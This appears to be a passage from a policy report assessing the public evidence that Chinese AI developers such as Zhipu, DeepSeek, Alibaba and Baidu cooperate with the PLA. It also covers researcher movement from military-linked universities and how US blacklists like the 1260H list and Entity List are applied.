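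A large civilian market produces suppliers who know how to install these models. 100 Trust sells servers to state-owned finance companies as well as to the PLA, and both kinds of customer require largely the same skills. An engineer who has made DeepSeek run reliably on a bank's closed network can do it on a military one, if the engineer or the employer has the right clearance. This helps the PLA because it often allows only three to six months for delivery, and because it does not have to pay the full cost of training those engineers.

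Civilian customers also help pay for moving Chinese AI onto Chinese chips. Banks and ministries that run DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips give Huawei and its partners more reason to fix the software, and PLA units can use the improved version. Beijing has pressed companies to use domestic hardware, and Cheung says the PLA made more use in 2025 of contractors that claim to use only Chinese-made parts. Military researchers still use American chips, though. Reuters counted 35 patent applications from NUDT and the Seven Sons over two years that referred to Nvidia's A100, compared with 15 on AI that cited Ascend.

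*Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that cheap open models help put AI into factories, logistics networks and robots, where experience from real-world use can help improve later systems. According to NDTV, China's central and local governments subsidize research on models small enough for drones, satellites and other devices with little computing power. A small model built for a delivery drone could also suit a military drone, though it would need different training.

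Civilian experience only partly prepares suppliers for war. Suppliers can learn from hospitals how to stop a model from inventing a diagnosis, and from city offices how staff misuse it, but neither setting involves jamming or an opponent who feeds the system false information. The PLA needs its own data and exercises for those problems.

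## Evidence of direct cooperation between AI developers and the military

Any supplier can respond to a military tender with a published model, without the developer's involvement. Direct cooperation by the developer would leave other evidence, such as a contract naming it as the seller, a paper its engineers wrote with military co-authors, or a military unit running a version the company never published. The public record contains almost no such evidence. The main claims concern Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, and most come from American officials and members of Congress who have published little of what they know.

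### Zhipu

According to IANS, the military buyer behind the October 2024 notice for Zhipu's GLM models wanted to run them on an office network and adapt them for local use. By then, Zhipu had published the weights of some small GLM models but kept its flagship, GLM-4, closed. Any integrator could have supplied a small model, but the flagship would have had to come from Zhipu, whose main business was installing models on customers' premises. The model version and winning bidder are unknown, so it is unclear whether an integrator supplied a small model or Zhipu supplied the flagship, or whether the buyer signed a contract.

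In an annex to their November 2026 report, the House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence (intercepting communications), cyber espionage and electronic warfare. From the visits they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the bureau had a channel to each other, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

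The committees' confidence rating applies to the channel, which they inferred from the visits. American intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks the corroboration for a higher rating. If the committees meant the same, they were acknowledging that they could be wrong. "Associated with" is also vague and could cover serving officers, civilian staff or contractors. The public account takes up less than a page of the House Homeland Security Committee's report, but the report also has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published. IANS did not publish a reply from Zhipu.

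Zhipu was withholding the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, which gave a cyber-espionage unit an obvious reason to visit. The visitors may have wanted early access to the model (the third level of access) or paid help with a published one (the second level). They may also have come to recruit staff or to discuss the flaws that Zhipu's models had found. The repeated visits make a single sales demonstration unlikely, but they are consistent with all of these explanations.

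Those flaws were already reaching the Chinese state. The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* (October 2026), a Bloomberg story, describes a ledger of software flaws that Zhipu put online on 14 August. The consulting firm Garnaut Global, run by two former national security officials from Australia and the United States, counted 2,436 flaws in products from Microsoft, Intel, Google and other Western companies. It found that Zhipu had told the software makers about only 5% of them, roughly 120. Ten days later Zhipu replaced the ledger with a notice that the Chinese government would manage the flaws through several databases, including one run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency.

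This arrangement gives the ministry a chance to use the flaws before anyone fixes them, and it is the clearest public sign that Zhipu's models could help Chinese state hackers. But the ministry is a civilian agency outside the PLA's chain of command, and nobody has shown that the Cyberspace Force can use its database. It is also unclear whether Zhipu volunteered the information or was told to share it.

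Bloomberg also found an older link to the same ministry. From January 2018 to December 2021, four of Zhipu's founders worked on a research project with the China General Technology Research Institute, which paid part of the project's budget of 2.94 million yuan (about $440,000). Britain's MI5 warned in September 2026 that the institute has "very strong ties" to the ministry and exists mainly to fund research that improves the ministry's spying. One of the four founders, Li Juanzi, led the project with an engineer from the institute and a professor at Southeast University. The other three, including Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, produced papers, patents or software for the project. The researchers wanted to analyse social media posts, detect events, map people's connections and build a knowledge base of "China-related key persons".

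The project's own 78-page report, available on a Chinese government website, documents the founders' participation. It is unclear whether the founders knew of the alleged intelligence link, and MI5 did not mention Zhipu. The project began before the company existed, and its sponsor was not a military body. The case shows that Zhipu's leaders have worked on surveillance technology with a state partner, but not that the company gave the PLA a model.

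Neither Zhipu nor the four founders replied to Bloomberg. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department had moved to put Zhipu on the Entity List for allegedly advancing China's military with its AI research. Zhipu said then that the decision lacked a factual basis, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*.

### DeepSeek

In June 2025, a senior US State Department official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this effort went "above and beyond open-source access" to the company's models, and that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. These remarks matter more than the official's count of 150 procurement records, because they describe something the company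 did. However, the full story, carried by NDTV as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, names no institution, service or date, and it cites no second source for the military claim.

"Support" can also include help that has nothing to do with AI. The same official alleged that DeepSeek shares user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, which would support an intelligence operation even if no DeepSeek engineer had ever worked with the PLA. "Technology services" is just as broad and could mean anything from setting up a chatbot to training a special model. If the official was right, DeepSeek was at least at the second level, but the remarks do not establish that the PLA received anything unpublished.

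In October 2025 a State Department spokesperson repeated the accusation in almost the same words, in a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post carried. The department now stood behind the claim publicly, but the quoted statement added no evidence and did not repeat that the help went beyond open-source access. American agencies may have informants or intercepted messages that they cannot reveal, so the lack of published proof does not make the claim false. But outsiders have to take the claim on trust from a government that was in a trade conflict with China and wanted to keep China from getting advanced chips.

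China's government rejected the claim without discussing the details. On 26 June, a Defence Ministry spokesman objected to "any slander and smear against the Chinese side" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions in June or October. Its silence is hard to interpret, because an admission would invite American sanctions and a denial might look disloyal at home.

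In December 2025 nine Republican committee chairs in Congress asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its list of Chinese military companies. According to Lokmat Times' *Nine US lawmakers urge War Department to list Chinese tech firms*, they cited a Jamestown Foundation report that DeepSeek had defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. In Cheung and Lau's study for Jamestown, that figure is for 100 Trust, the server maker. Either the lawmakers or the press seem to have attributed 100 Trust's income to DeepSeek.

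John Moolenaar's January 2026 letter to the US commerce secretary, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), draws on company documents, but they concern DeepSeek's relationship with Nvidia. According to the letter, Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek train its V3 model much more efficiently. The training took 2.788 million hours of computing on H800 chips, less than American developers typically need for a model of that class. Nvidia also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for its business customers.

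For evidence of military use, Moolenaar relied on the Jamestown study and an FDD policy brief whose title refers to "non-combat duties". He cited them for DeepSeek's use in military hospitals and defence mobilization units, neither of which requires any contact between DeepSeek and the PLA. In its press release announcing the letter, the House Select Committee on China went further and claimed that the PLA had procured the Nvidia products that DeepSeek used, but the letter documents no such purchase.

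Nvidia's records cover 2024, and Moolenaar accepted that nothing public at the time linked DeepSeek's technology to the military. According to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, Nvidia replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces, and that it would make no sense for them to depend on American technology. The reply concerns chips and does not settle whether Nvidia's advice ended up helping the PLA through a published model.

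### Alibaba

On 14 November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House national security memo that drew on declassified intelligence and accused Alibaba of giving technical support to Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States. According to the newspaper, officials alleged that Alibaba gave the Chinese authorities and the PLA customer data, including internet addresses and payment records, as well as AI-related services. They also alleged that Alibaba employees had passed on knowledge of "zero-day" flaws, which are security holes unknown to the software's maker.

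The Financial Times could not verify the allegations. Alibaba called them completely false and suggested that whoever leaked the memo wanted to undermine the trade truce that Trump and Xi had reached two weeks earlier. The White House had not published the memo, so outsiders could not examine its wording or the intelligence behind it.

If the claim about employees is true, the PLA would have the third level of access, because it would be getting expert knowledge that ordinary customers can't buy. But most of the reported allegations concern Alibaba's cloud business and the data it holds, not Qwen. A cloud company can be very useful to an intelligence service without providing a language model. The alleged AI services could have been made specially for the military, or they could be the same ones Alibaba sells to any business.

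### Baidu

The allegation that Baidu cooperated with the Chinese military began with a paper by military researchers. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a laboratory at the PLA's Information Engineering University, then part of the Strategic Support Force, had tested its own AI system with the commercial chatbots Ernie, from Baidu, and Spark, from iFlytek. The system turned battlefield information into text, passed it to a chatbot and used the replies to predict what an opponent would do. In one experiment the researchers had Ernie predict the next move of American forces in a simulation based on Libya in 2011.

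Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell more than 10% on the next trading day. The company denied any partnership with the university and said the researchers had used the public version of Ernie, if they had used it at all. That explanation fits what the newspaper described. Ernie's weights were closed at the time, so Baidu might have been able to find the laboratory's questions in its logs, but it had no particular reason to look for them.

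Military use of a closed model is therefore not proof of cooperation by its developer either. Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and the defence industry had very likely used models including OpenAI's. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and nobody takes the reported use of its models as a sign that it agreed to help.

Baidu's joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group is better evidence, because Baidu had to agree to it. If the two companies shared staff there, the laboratory would come close to the third level. However, China Electronics Technology Group is a state arms company rather than part of the PLA, and there is little public information about what the laboratory produced or whether the PLA used it.

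### Grading the cases

None of these claims reaches the fourth level, military control of a company's research. The grades below rate only the public evidence that the developer helped the military, not evidence that the military uses its models.

| Case | Level of access if the claim is true | What the public evidence establishes | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu: October 2024 tender | 1, or 2 if Zhipu did the installation | A military buyer wanted GLM on an office network | Very weak |
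| Zhipu: visits by people linked to the Cyberspace Force | 2 or 3, depending on what they discussed | Two House committees reported repeated contact | Moderate for contact, weak for help |
| Zhipu: flaws sent to state databases | Outside the four levels, since the state receives findings and not the model | The spy ministry runs one of the databases, according to Garnaut Global | Moderate for help to the state, very weak for the PLA |
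| Zhipu: founders' research project | 3, but for an institute allegedly tied to the spy ministry | Four founders took part | Strong for participation, very weak for the PLA |
| DeepSeek: State Department claims | 2, possibly 3 | Two officials made the accusation and published no documents | Weak |
| DeepSeek: letter on Nvidia's help | 1 | Nvidia helped DeepSeek | None |
| Alibaba: White House memo | 2 or 3 | The Financial Times reported claims that it could not verify | Weak |
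| Baidu: laboratory test of Ernie | Below 1, since the weights were closed and the chatbot was public | Military researchers reported using Ernie | None |
| Baidu: joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group | 3, through an arms company | Baidu agreed to work with a major PLA supplier | Moderate for the arms industry, weak for the PLA |

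## Movement of researchers between military-linked universities and AI companies

A published model does not include its engineers' experience, such as knowing why some training runs failed. The PLA could acquire some of that knowledge from researchers, without a contract. Chinese AI engineers often studied at universities that also do military research, and some still write papers with colleagues there or hold posts at both a university and a company. Such ties are common, and most are not evidence that a company works with the military.

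### The universities

The Seven Sons of National Defence are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. *The Seven Sons of National Defense* (Murphy 2024) describes them as neither civilian universities nor purely military academies. They answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), not the Ministry of Education. MIIT funds them and plays a large part in appointing their presidents and Party secretaries, but it also regulates civilian telecoms and software.

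The group's membership is partly a result of administrative history. China copied the Soviet practice of giving ministries their own universities, and most of those universities came under other authorities after a reform in 1999. The original seven, chosen in 1961, included Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the forerunner of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, both of which have since left. Universities outside the group also do defence research. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University, where his supervisor's research reportedly included drone swarms and battlefield systems.

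NUDT, which trains the PLA's technical officers, is different because it reports to the Central Military Commission. Its graduates would mostly join AI companies after leaving the service.

The Seven Sons are the arms industry's main source of recruits. CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* examined 2019 employment data from 45 elite universities and found that state-owned defence companies had directly hired 6,000 graduates from 29 of them. About 4,500, or three quarters, came from the Seven Sons, and far more had advanced degrees than bachelor's degrees. But each of the seven has tens of thousands of students, so most of that year's graduates must have gone elsewhere, including to civilian technology companies.

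### What moves, and in which direction

| Channel | Main direction | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| A company hires a graduate | University to company | Engineering skills, sometimes knowledge of military problems |
| A student intern returns to campus | Company to university | Unpublished methods and practical experience |
| A defence scholarship | University to arms industry | The graduate |
| A co-authored paper | Both | A method that other readers also get on publication |
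| A joint laboratory | Both | Data, staff time and unpublished results |
| A company researcher keeps a university post | Both, for as long as the post lasts | Advice, students and research plans |

Hiring by AI companies is the most common channel, and it mostly benefits the companies. A Beihang graduate who joins DeepSeek brings what she learned at Beihang, but the university gains nothing from DeepSeek unless she stays in touch. Defence scholarships typically pay students who promise to work in the defence sector after graduation, so they draw engineers away from AI companies.

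Internships may be more useful to the military. DeepSeek's team in January 2025 included current students as well as graduates, according to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025). A doctoral student who spends a year helping to train a large model and then returns to a defence laboratory could explain why the laboratory's training runs fail. Confidentiality agreements may limit what the student passes on, but advice between colleagues is hard to police. The student would still lack the company's chips and data.

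Joint laboratories, such as Baidu's with China Electronics Technology Group, and university posts allow longer exchanges. Some of Zhipu's founders are also professors at Tsinghua University. A professor in that position can assign a student to a state-funded project and discuss Zhipu's next GLM model on the same day, and no contract would record what passed between the two projects.

### What the studies of DeepSeek found

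Most of the published research on AI company staff concerns DeepSeek, because the company lists its contributors by name. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers. OpenAlex, a free database of academic publications, had records for 211 of them and affiliations for 201. Of those 201, 111 (55%) had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had studied or worked at an American one.

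The Hoover Institution at Stanford, which published the study, updated it in June 2026 to cover two more papers, bringing the pool to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had been only at Chinese institutions. This percentage is not strictly comparable with the earlier figure, because the share of authors without a known affiliation rose from a tenth to nearly a quarter.

Both studies examine whether China can train its own AI researchers, but neither reports what share of researchers has military ties. In the 2025 figures, the Chinese Academy of Sciences had the most authors, with 53 of 211, followed by Peking University with 21, Tsinghua with 16, and Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing universities with 10 each. No single one of the Seven Sons can therefore have had more than 10, or about 5%.

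The answer also depends heavily on which institutions count as military-linked. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is mainly a civilian research body, but some of its institutes sell AI to the PLA. If the whole academy is counted, a quarter of DeepSeek's authors have a military-linked affiliation, though many of them may have studied at an institute that has never had a military customer.

These counts also include people who are not researchers. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 30 worked on labelling data and 17 on business and compliance.

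Exovera's company profile *DeepSeek* (2025) counted 139 research and development staff and described most of them as new graduates, doctoral students, or people one or two years out of leading Chinese universities. The profile names four of these universities, and one of them, Beihang, is among the Seven Sons. It does not give how many staff came from each.

Exiger, an American company that sells risk-screening software, made much larger claims in *DeepSeek's Deception*, also from 2025. It said DeepSeek's researchers had worked on 396 AI projects funded by the PLA and had past or current affiliations with 42 state talent-recruitment programmes and more than 375 government-affiliated entities.

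The last figure is less striking than it sounds because the state runs nearly all Chinese universities and research institutes. These make up most of the 368 Chinese institutions linked to the authors Zegart and Johnston studied over their careers. Counting every Chinese university on the authors' records would give roughly the same number.

The 396 projects are more serious, but the public summary does not give their dates, their subjects or the number of people involved. OpenAlex lists an average of 61 works for each of DeepSeek's authors, or nearly 13,000 in total, with joint papers counted more than once. A few well-published people could account for several hundred military-funded projects. The summary also describes these projects as ties beyond DeepSeek's own publications, so they do not establish the claim in the report's subtitle that the Chinese military funded DeepSeek's research.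 For example, a PLA grant to a professor's laboratory in 2021 would have paid for that laboratory's work, even if one of its students joined DeepSeek in 2023.

In *Exiger Threat Analysis Tool Reveals DeepSeek's Ties to Chinese Military*, Smith repeats a claim, which she attributes to The New York Times, that dozens of DeepSeek's researchers were involved in developing and testing China's nuclear weapons. China last tested a nuclear weapon in 1996, when most of DeepSeek's recent graduates were small children or not yet born. The claim could refer to computer simulations, or to people who had studied at or published with an institute that also works on weapons. Some researchers could also have been misidentified.

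### Errors in matching names

All these studies depend on matching a name on a DeepSeek paper to the right person's earlier work. This is difficult because many Chinese people share a surname and the Latin spelling of their names hides differences between Chinese characters. If a database merges two people called Zhang Wei, an engineer at an AI company can appear to have published on missile guidance.

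The 2025 study contains likely examples. Zegart and Johnston credit Zhenda Xie, one of the 31 people who contributed to all five papers, with eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles and at Optica, an American society for optics researchers. According to College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study*, a blog post that checked biographies, Xie was educated entirely in China and was an intern at Microsoft Research Asia. The database has probably merged him with an optics researcher of the same name. It also shows Liang Wenfeng moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University and then built a hedge fund in China.

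Exovera's profile says that DeepSeek employed no researchers who had returned from abroad. This contradicts the American affiliations reported in the 2025 study, though the merged profiles may explain part of the difference.

Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, measured how often such databases make errors. They sampled 900 Chinese, 900 American and 900 European scholars who had published in leading journals. Among the Chinese scholars, OpenAlex had split 87 people across several profiles and had no profile for 72. In Clarivate, a commercial database, 40 profiles of Chinese scholars combined more than one person, compared with 5 for Americans and 171 for Europeans, so Chinese names are not the only cause. AI agents compiled the reference list that Zhao and Chen treated as correct, so their own figures may include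 errors.

Databases can also attach a paper to the wrong institution. In 2026 OpenAlex checked 192 organisations on government watch lists. It reports in *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* that it removed 6,191 false links, about a quarter of 1% of the affiliation entries it examined. A Japanese engineering firm, for example, had been linked to a similarly named Chinese entity on the US Entity List. OpenAlex advises analysts to confirm every match by hand and warns that its database also misses some real links.

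### Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent

There seems to be no comparable count of military-linked staff at the other large developers. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, which is not one of the Seven Sons. Four of Zhipu's founders worked on a surveillance project. This is better evidence than Exiger's totals because the project's own report names them, but it does not tie them to the PLA.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and then at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. His career is weak evidence about the rest of the company.

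Alibaba and Tencent would be harder to study. Both employ tens of thousands of people, most of whom never work on AI models, and their researchers publish with many universities. Anyone counting Seven Sons graduates would find many at either company, but would also find them at a Chinese bank or games studio.

### The base rate

If the Seven Sons train a tenth of the engineers whom AI laboratories recruit, a laboratory with 200 staff that ignored military ties in hiring would be expected to employ about 20 of their graduates. Having 20 such graduates would therefore give no reason to suspect the laboratory.

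Bayes' rule makes the point more exactly:

odds of military work after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the laboratory does military work ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not)

If both kinds of laboratory are equally likely to have 20 such employees, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. A count of 60 would be more notable, but it might only reflect the laboratory's proximity to Beihang. The sensible comparison is with civilian companies in the same city that hire people with the same skills, which neither the Hoover studies nor Exiger's summary includes.

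American policy has probably also raised the share of graduates from military-linked universities at Chinese AI companies. In May 2020 the Trump administration suspended visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion, which effectively covered the Seven Sons. Since then, graduates of universities such as Beihang have had more reason to stay in China and join companies such as DeepSeek instead of pursuing doctorates in the United States.

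False matches are a further problem when real ties are rare. If 2 of the 200 staff hold a military post and the database wrongly assigns one to 3% of the other 198, it would flag about 8 people, 6 of them wrongly. Checking each case by hand matters more as ties become rarer.

### A degree, a defence paper and a military post

A degree from one of the Seven Sons is reasonable grounds for a closer look if the person worked in a laboratory that designs weapons, but a computer science graduate may never have worked on a military project. Murphy similarly thinks that academic partnerships with the seven universities carry a heightened risk, but that whether to enter one should depend on the project, the people and the field.

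A paper written with military co-authors is better evidence, because the researcher chose to take part. Its value depends on the date, the subject and the funder. If an engineer wrote a paper on drone navigation as a student and later joined Moonshot, he brought military knowledge to a civilian company. If he wrote it while working at Moonshot and listed the company as his affiliation, Moonshot may have lent its staff to the research, which would be the third level of access. The ChatBIT paper had no authors from a frontier developer.

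A current military post is the strongest evidence of the three. A person who works for an AI company and an Academy of Military Sciences institute at the same time has a duty to both, and could regularly pass unpublished methods between them. Exiger's summary combines past and current affiliations, so readers cannot tell how many of its ties are current military posts. Even a current post would not show that the company's managers had agreed to help the PLA.

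### Limits on travel

The clearest sign of state control over AI researchers is the restriction of their travel abroad. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might have them detained and use them as a bargaining chip. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company, was holding their passports.

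Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek may have had its own commercial reasons, since rivals wanted to hire its engineers. But many Chinese officials and managers of state companies also have to hand in their passports. If the reports are right, the state has extended a control it normally applies to its own employees to some private engineers, without taking over their company.

The travel limits keep an engineer's skills in China, where the PLA might one day call on them, but they do not assign her to a military project. She still works for DeepSeek, which decides what she does. The limits could also make recruitment harder. The Hoover update found that 80 DeepSeek authors had been at an American institution, and that they were the most cited group in the company. Some of those records are probably wrong, but a Chinese researcher now working in California has good reason to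 hesitate over a job that might make her lose her passport.

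## US military designations of Chinese AI companies and their evidence

The US government has blacklisted four of the seven frontier developers. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list, and Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Civilian federal agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. A company can count as a "Chinese military company" because of its ties to a civilian ministry, even if it has never sold anything to the armed forces. A listing therefore doesn't prove that a company works for the PLA, although politicians and news reports often treat it as proof.

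### Four legal instruments

| Instrument | Legal test | Standard of proof | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1260H list (Pentagon) | The company operates in the United States, directly or indirectly, and either has ties to the PLA or certain state bodies or is a "military-civil fusion contributor" | The defence secretary decides on the most recent information available; a court then asks whether substantial evidence supports the decision | No Pentagon or Homeland Security contracts, and no Energy Department support of certain kinds |
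| Entity List (Commerce Department) | The company has been involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or there is a significant risk that it will be | Reasonable cause to believe so, based on specific facts | Exporters need a licence to supply it, which the department usually refuses |
| Military end-user rule (Commerce Department) | The buyer belongs to a military, police or intelligence body, or its work is intended to support military uses | The exporter knows this, or is aware that it is very probable | Exporters need a licence for the goods that the rule covers |
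| Exclusion and removal order (Department of Homeland Security) | The product poses a security risk to the government's supply chain | The secretary's judgement, after a recommendation from a council of several agencies | Civilian agencies must stop buying the product and remove it |

All four instruments restrict what Americans can sell to a company or buy from it, so they don't stop the PLA from downloading Qwen or paying Zhipu's engineers.

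Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish its list every year until the end of 2030. According to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026), a listing does not by itself impose sanctions or forbid ordinary business with the company. But it raises the risk that the US Treasury will add the company to its separate list of Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not trade.

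Unlike the other three, the military end-user rule binds exporters even when no official has named the buyer. The Commerce Department publishes a list of known military end users, but the list is incomplete and exporters have to investigate their own customers. The department has also said that being on an earlier Pentagon list is a "red flag" that requires the exporter to look more closely. An American firm selling covered equipment to Baidu would therefore have more to check now that the Pentagon has listed Baidu, even though the Commerce Department has not.

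### Where the seven developers stand

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Developer | 1260H list | Entity List | Other federal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Listed in June 2026 for ties to SASAC and MIIT | Parent company not listed; a Singapore subsidiary added in November 2026 | Named in an advisory on distillation |
| Tencent | Listed since January 2025; the stated ground is now an indirect affiliation with the PLA | Not listed | None |
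| Baidu | Listed in June 2026, on the same grounds as Alibaba | Not listed | None |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | Not listed | Civilian agencies must remove its products; named in the advisory |
| Zhipu | Not listed | Listed since January 2025 | Named in the advisory |
| Moonshot AI | Not listed | Not listed | Named in the advisory |
| MiniMax | Not listed | Not listed | Named in the advisory |

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an advisory in September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), it accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with Beijing's awareness. The advisory had none of the legal effects of a listing and did not allege military work.

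The Pentagon's list does not closely match the public evidence of cooperation with the Chinese military. Two House committees reported repeated contact between Zhipu and people linked to the Cyberspace Force, and State Department officials accused DeepSeek of helping the military, yet neither company is on the list. Baidu is on it, but the published reason for listing Baidu does not include its joint laboratory with a state arms company.

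The requirement that a company operate in the United States may explain some of the gaps in the list. In June the Pentagon removed ten companies because it found they did not operate there. DeepSeek offers its chatbot to Americans, though officials may not think that counts as operating there. The law also refers to an "unclassified portion" of the list, so the Pentagon may have named other companies in secret. A developer's absence from the public list is therefore poor evidence that American officials have cleared it.

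### What makes a company a "contributor"

A company that operates in the United States can qualify for the 1260H list if it has a direct or indirect tie, such as ownership or affiliation, to the PLA or one of several state bodies. It can also qualify if the Pentagon identifies it as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Congress widened the contributor category in 2024, and it now includes companies affiliated with MIIT, SASAC, the PLA, the Ministry of State Security or the state agency for the defence industry. It also covers companies that knowingly receive help from certain state technology programmes, hold a military production licence, or are located in a military-civil fusion zone.

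The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the reasons for each listing. It lists Alibaba because the company is "indirectly affiliated with SASAC" and because its affiliation with MIIT makes it a military-civil fusion contributor. Baidu's entry is identical except for the name. If Alibaba is affiliated with MIIT, it meets the definition of a contributor even without evidence that it supplied the PLA, because Congress named the ministry in the law.

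Congress had some reason to do this, since MIIT and SASAC both have a role in the arms industry. But MIIT is also a civilian regulator, so every large Chinese internet company deals with it. SASAC's companies include mobile networks, airlines and the operator of the Three Gorges Dam, which are ordinary customers for a cloud business. The notice does not describe Alibaba's or Baidu's ties, so readers cannot tell whether "affiliated" means a shared business, a subsidy or a committee seat.

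The same label therefore covers very different companies. Aerospace CH UAV, which makes combat drones, is listed because it is indirectly owned by SASAC and directly affiliated with the PLA. The mapping company Geosun holds a military production licence, which is reasonable evidence that it makes something for the armed forces. JA Solar, which makes solar panels, is listed only because it holds two industrial titles, "little giant" and "single champion", which the Pentagon treats as help from China's military planning apparatus. Those titles, awarded for its solar panels, are not reasonable evidence that it makes anything for the armed forces.

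Tencent's entry is a single sentence, and the only reason it gives is an indirect affiliation with the PLA. This is the most direct accusation against any of the three developers and the least explained. The entry does not identify the company or institute that connects Tencent to the PLA, or show that the connection is related to AI.

The courts have not settled whether a company counts as a "contributor" automatically by meeting one of the definitions, or whether the Pentagon must also show that it helps the defence industry. In 2025, a district judge favoured requiring a separate finding. The appeals court left the question open in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) because both sides agreed that such a finding was necessary. If other courts adopt the stricter reading, an affiliation with MIIT would no longer be enough for the contributor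 category. Alibaba and Baidu could still stay on the list because of their alleged ties to SASAC, which fall under the first category.

### The list of 2026

The Pentagon announced a new 1260H list on 13 February 2026 and then withdrew it. The list had 154 companies, and officials never explained the withdrawal, according to Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* (2026). Diplomacy is a possible reason, since the US and China held trade talks in the first half of the year.

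On 8 June the Pentagon released the list again. DLA Piper (2026) found it almost identical to February's, except that two memory-chip makers, YMTC and CXMT, remained. The new list had 188 names, according to Cross (2026), compared with 134 in January 2025 by Takshashila's count. The difference between February's 154 and June's 188 is probably mostly due to how analysts count subsidiaries. In a press release quoted by Baker McKenzie (2026), the Pentagon presented the list as a response to military-civil fusion and to companies that "appear to be civilian entities".

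The June list mattered more than earlier ones because new contracting bans were about to start. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company. From June 2027 the ban will also cover indirect purchases, and contractors will not be able to supply certain products that include a listed company's goods or services (Morgan Lewis, 2026). An American software firm that built Qwen into a product for the Pentagon would then have a problem, even if it had downloaded the weights for free and never dealt with Alibaba.

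Under a third ban, in force since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not contract with any company that employs a lobbyist who also represents a listed company. Fortune (2026) reports that lobbyists had to choose between their Chinese clients and American defence contractors, and dropped the Chinese clients. Alibaba's court case began with this rule.

### Alibaba's case

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in a federal court in California on 23 June 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, Alibaba argued that the listing broke the rules for agency decisions, that the law was unconstitutionally vague, and that the Pentagon had denied it due process. It also argued that the lobbying ban violated its right to free speech.

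The Pentagon filed the evidence behind the listing on 30 July. Some of Alibaba's ties to the state were already public. In 2015 Alibaba and the state arms maker Norinco founded Qianxun, a satellite-positioning company. In 2023 a fund linked to China's internet regulator took 1% of one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries. Such a stake, called a "golden share", is small but gives the state special rights, such as a board seat.

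Alibaba's venture with Norinco gives the Pentagon a reasonable argument that Alibaba is indirectly affiliated with SASAC, which holds Norinco for the state. The venture also links Alibaba to the arms industry, and its business, precise satellite positioning, has military uses. But it does not show that Alibaba helped the PLA with AI. The golden share is weaker evidence for this listing, because it ties Alibaba to the internet regulator, not to SASAC or MIIT. Ordinary contracts with state companies would prove little, since almost every large supplier in China has them. A seat on a technical standards committee would prove even less, since American companies have also joined such committees in China.

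Alibaba replied that the Pentagon's findings "have no basis in fact or law". It denied any military ties and described its products as tools for retail, logistics and business customers, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The denial does not fully answer the listing, because the Pentagon had not accused Alibaba of a military tie in the ordinary sense. To get off the list, Alibaba has to show that its links to SASAC and MIIT do not amount to affiliation, or that the law is invalid. A White House memo separately claimed that Alibaba helped the PLA against American targets, but that claim is not among the published reasons for the listing.

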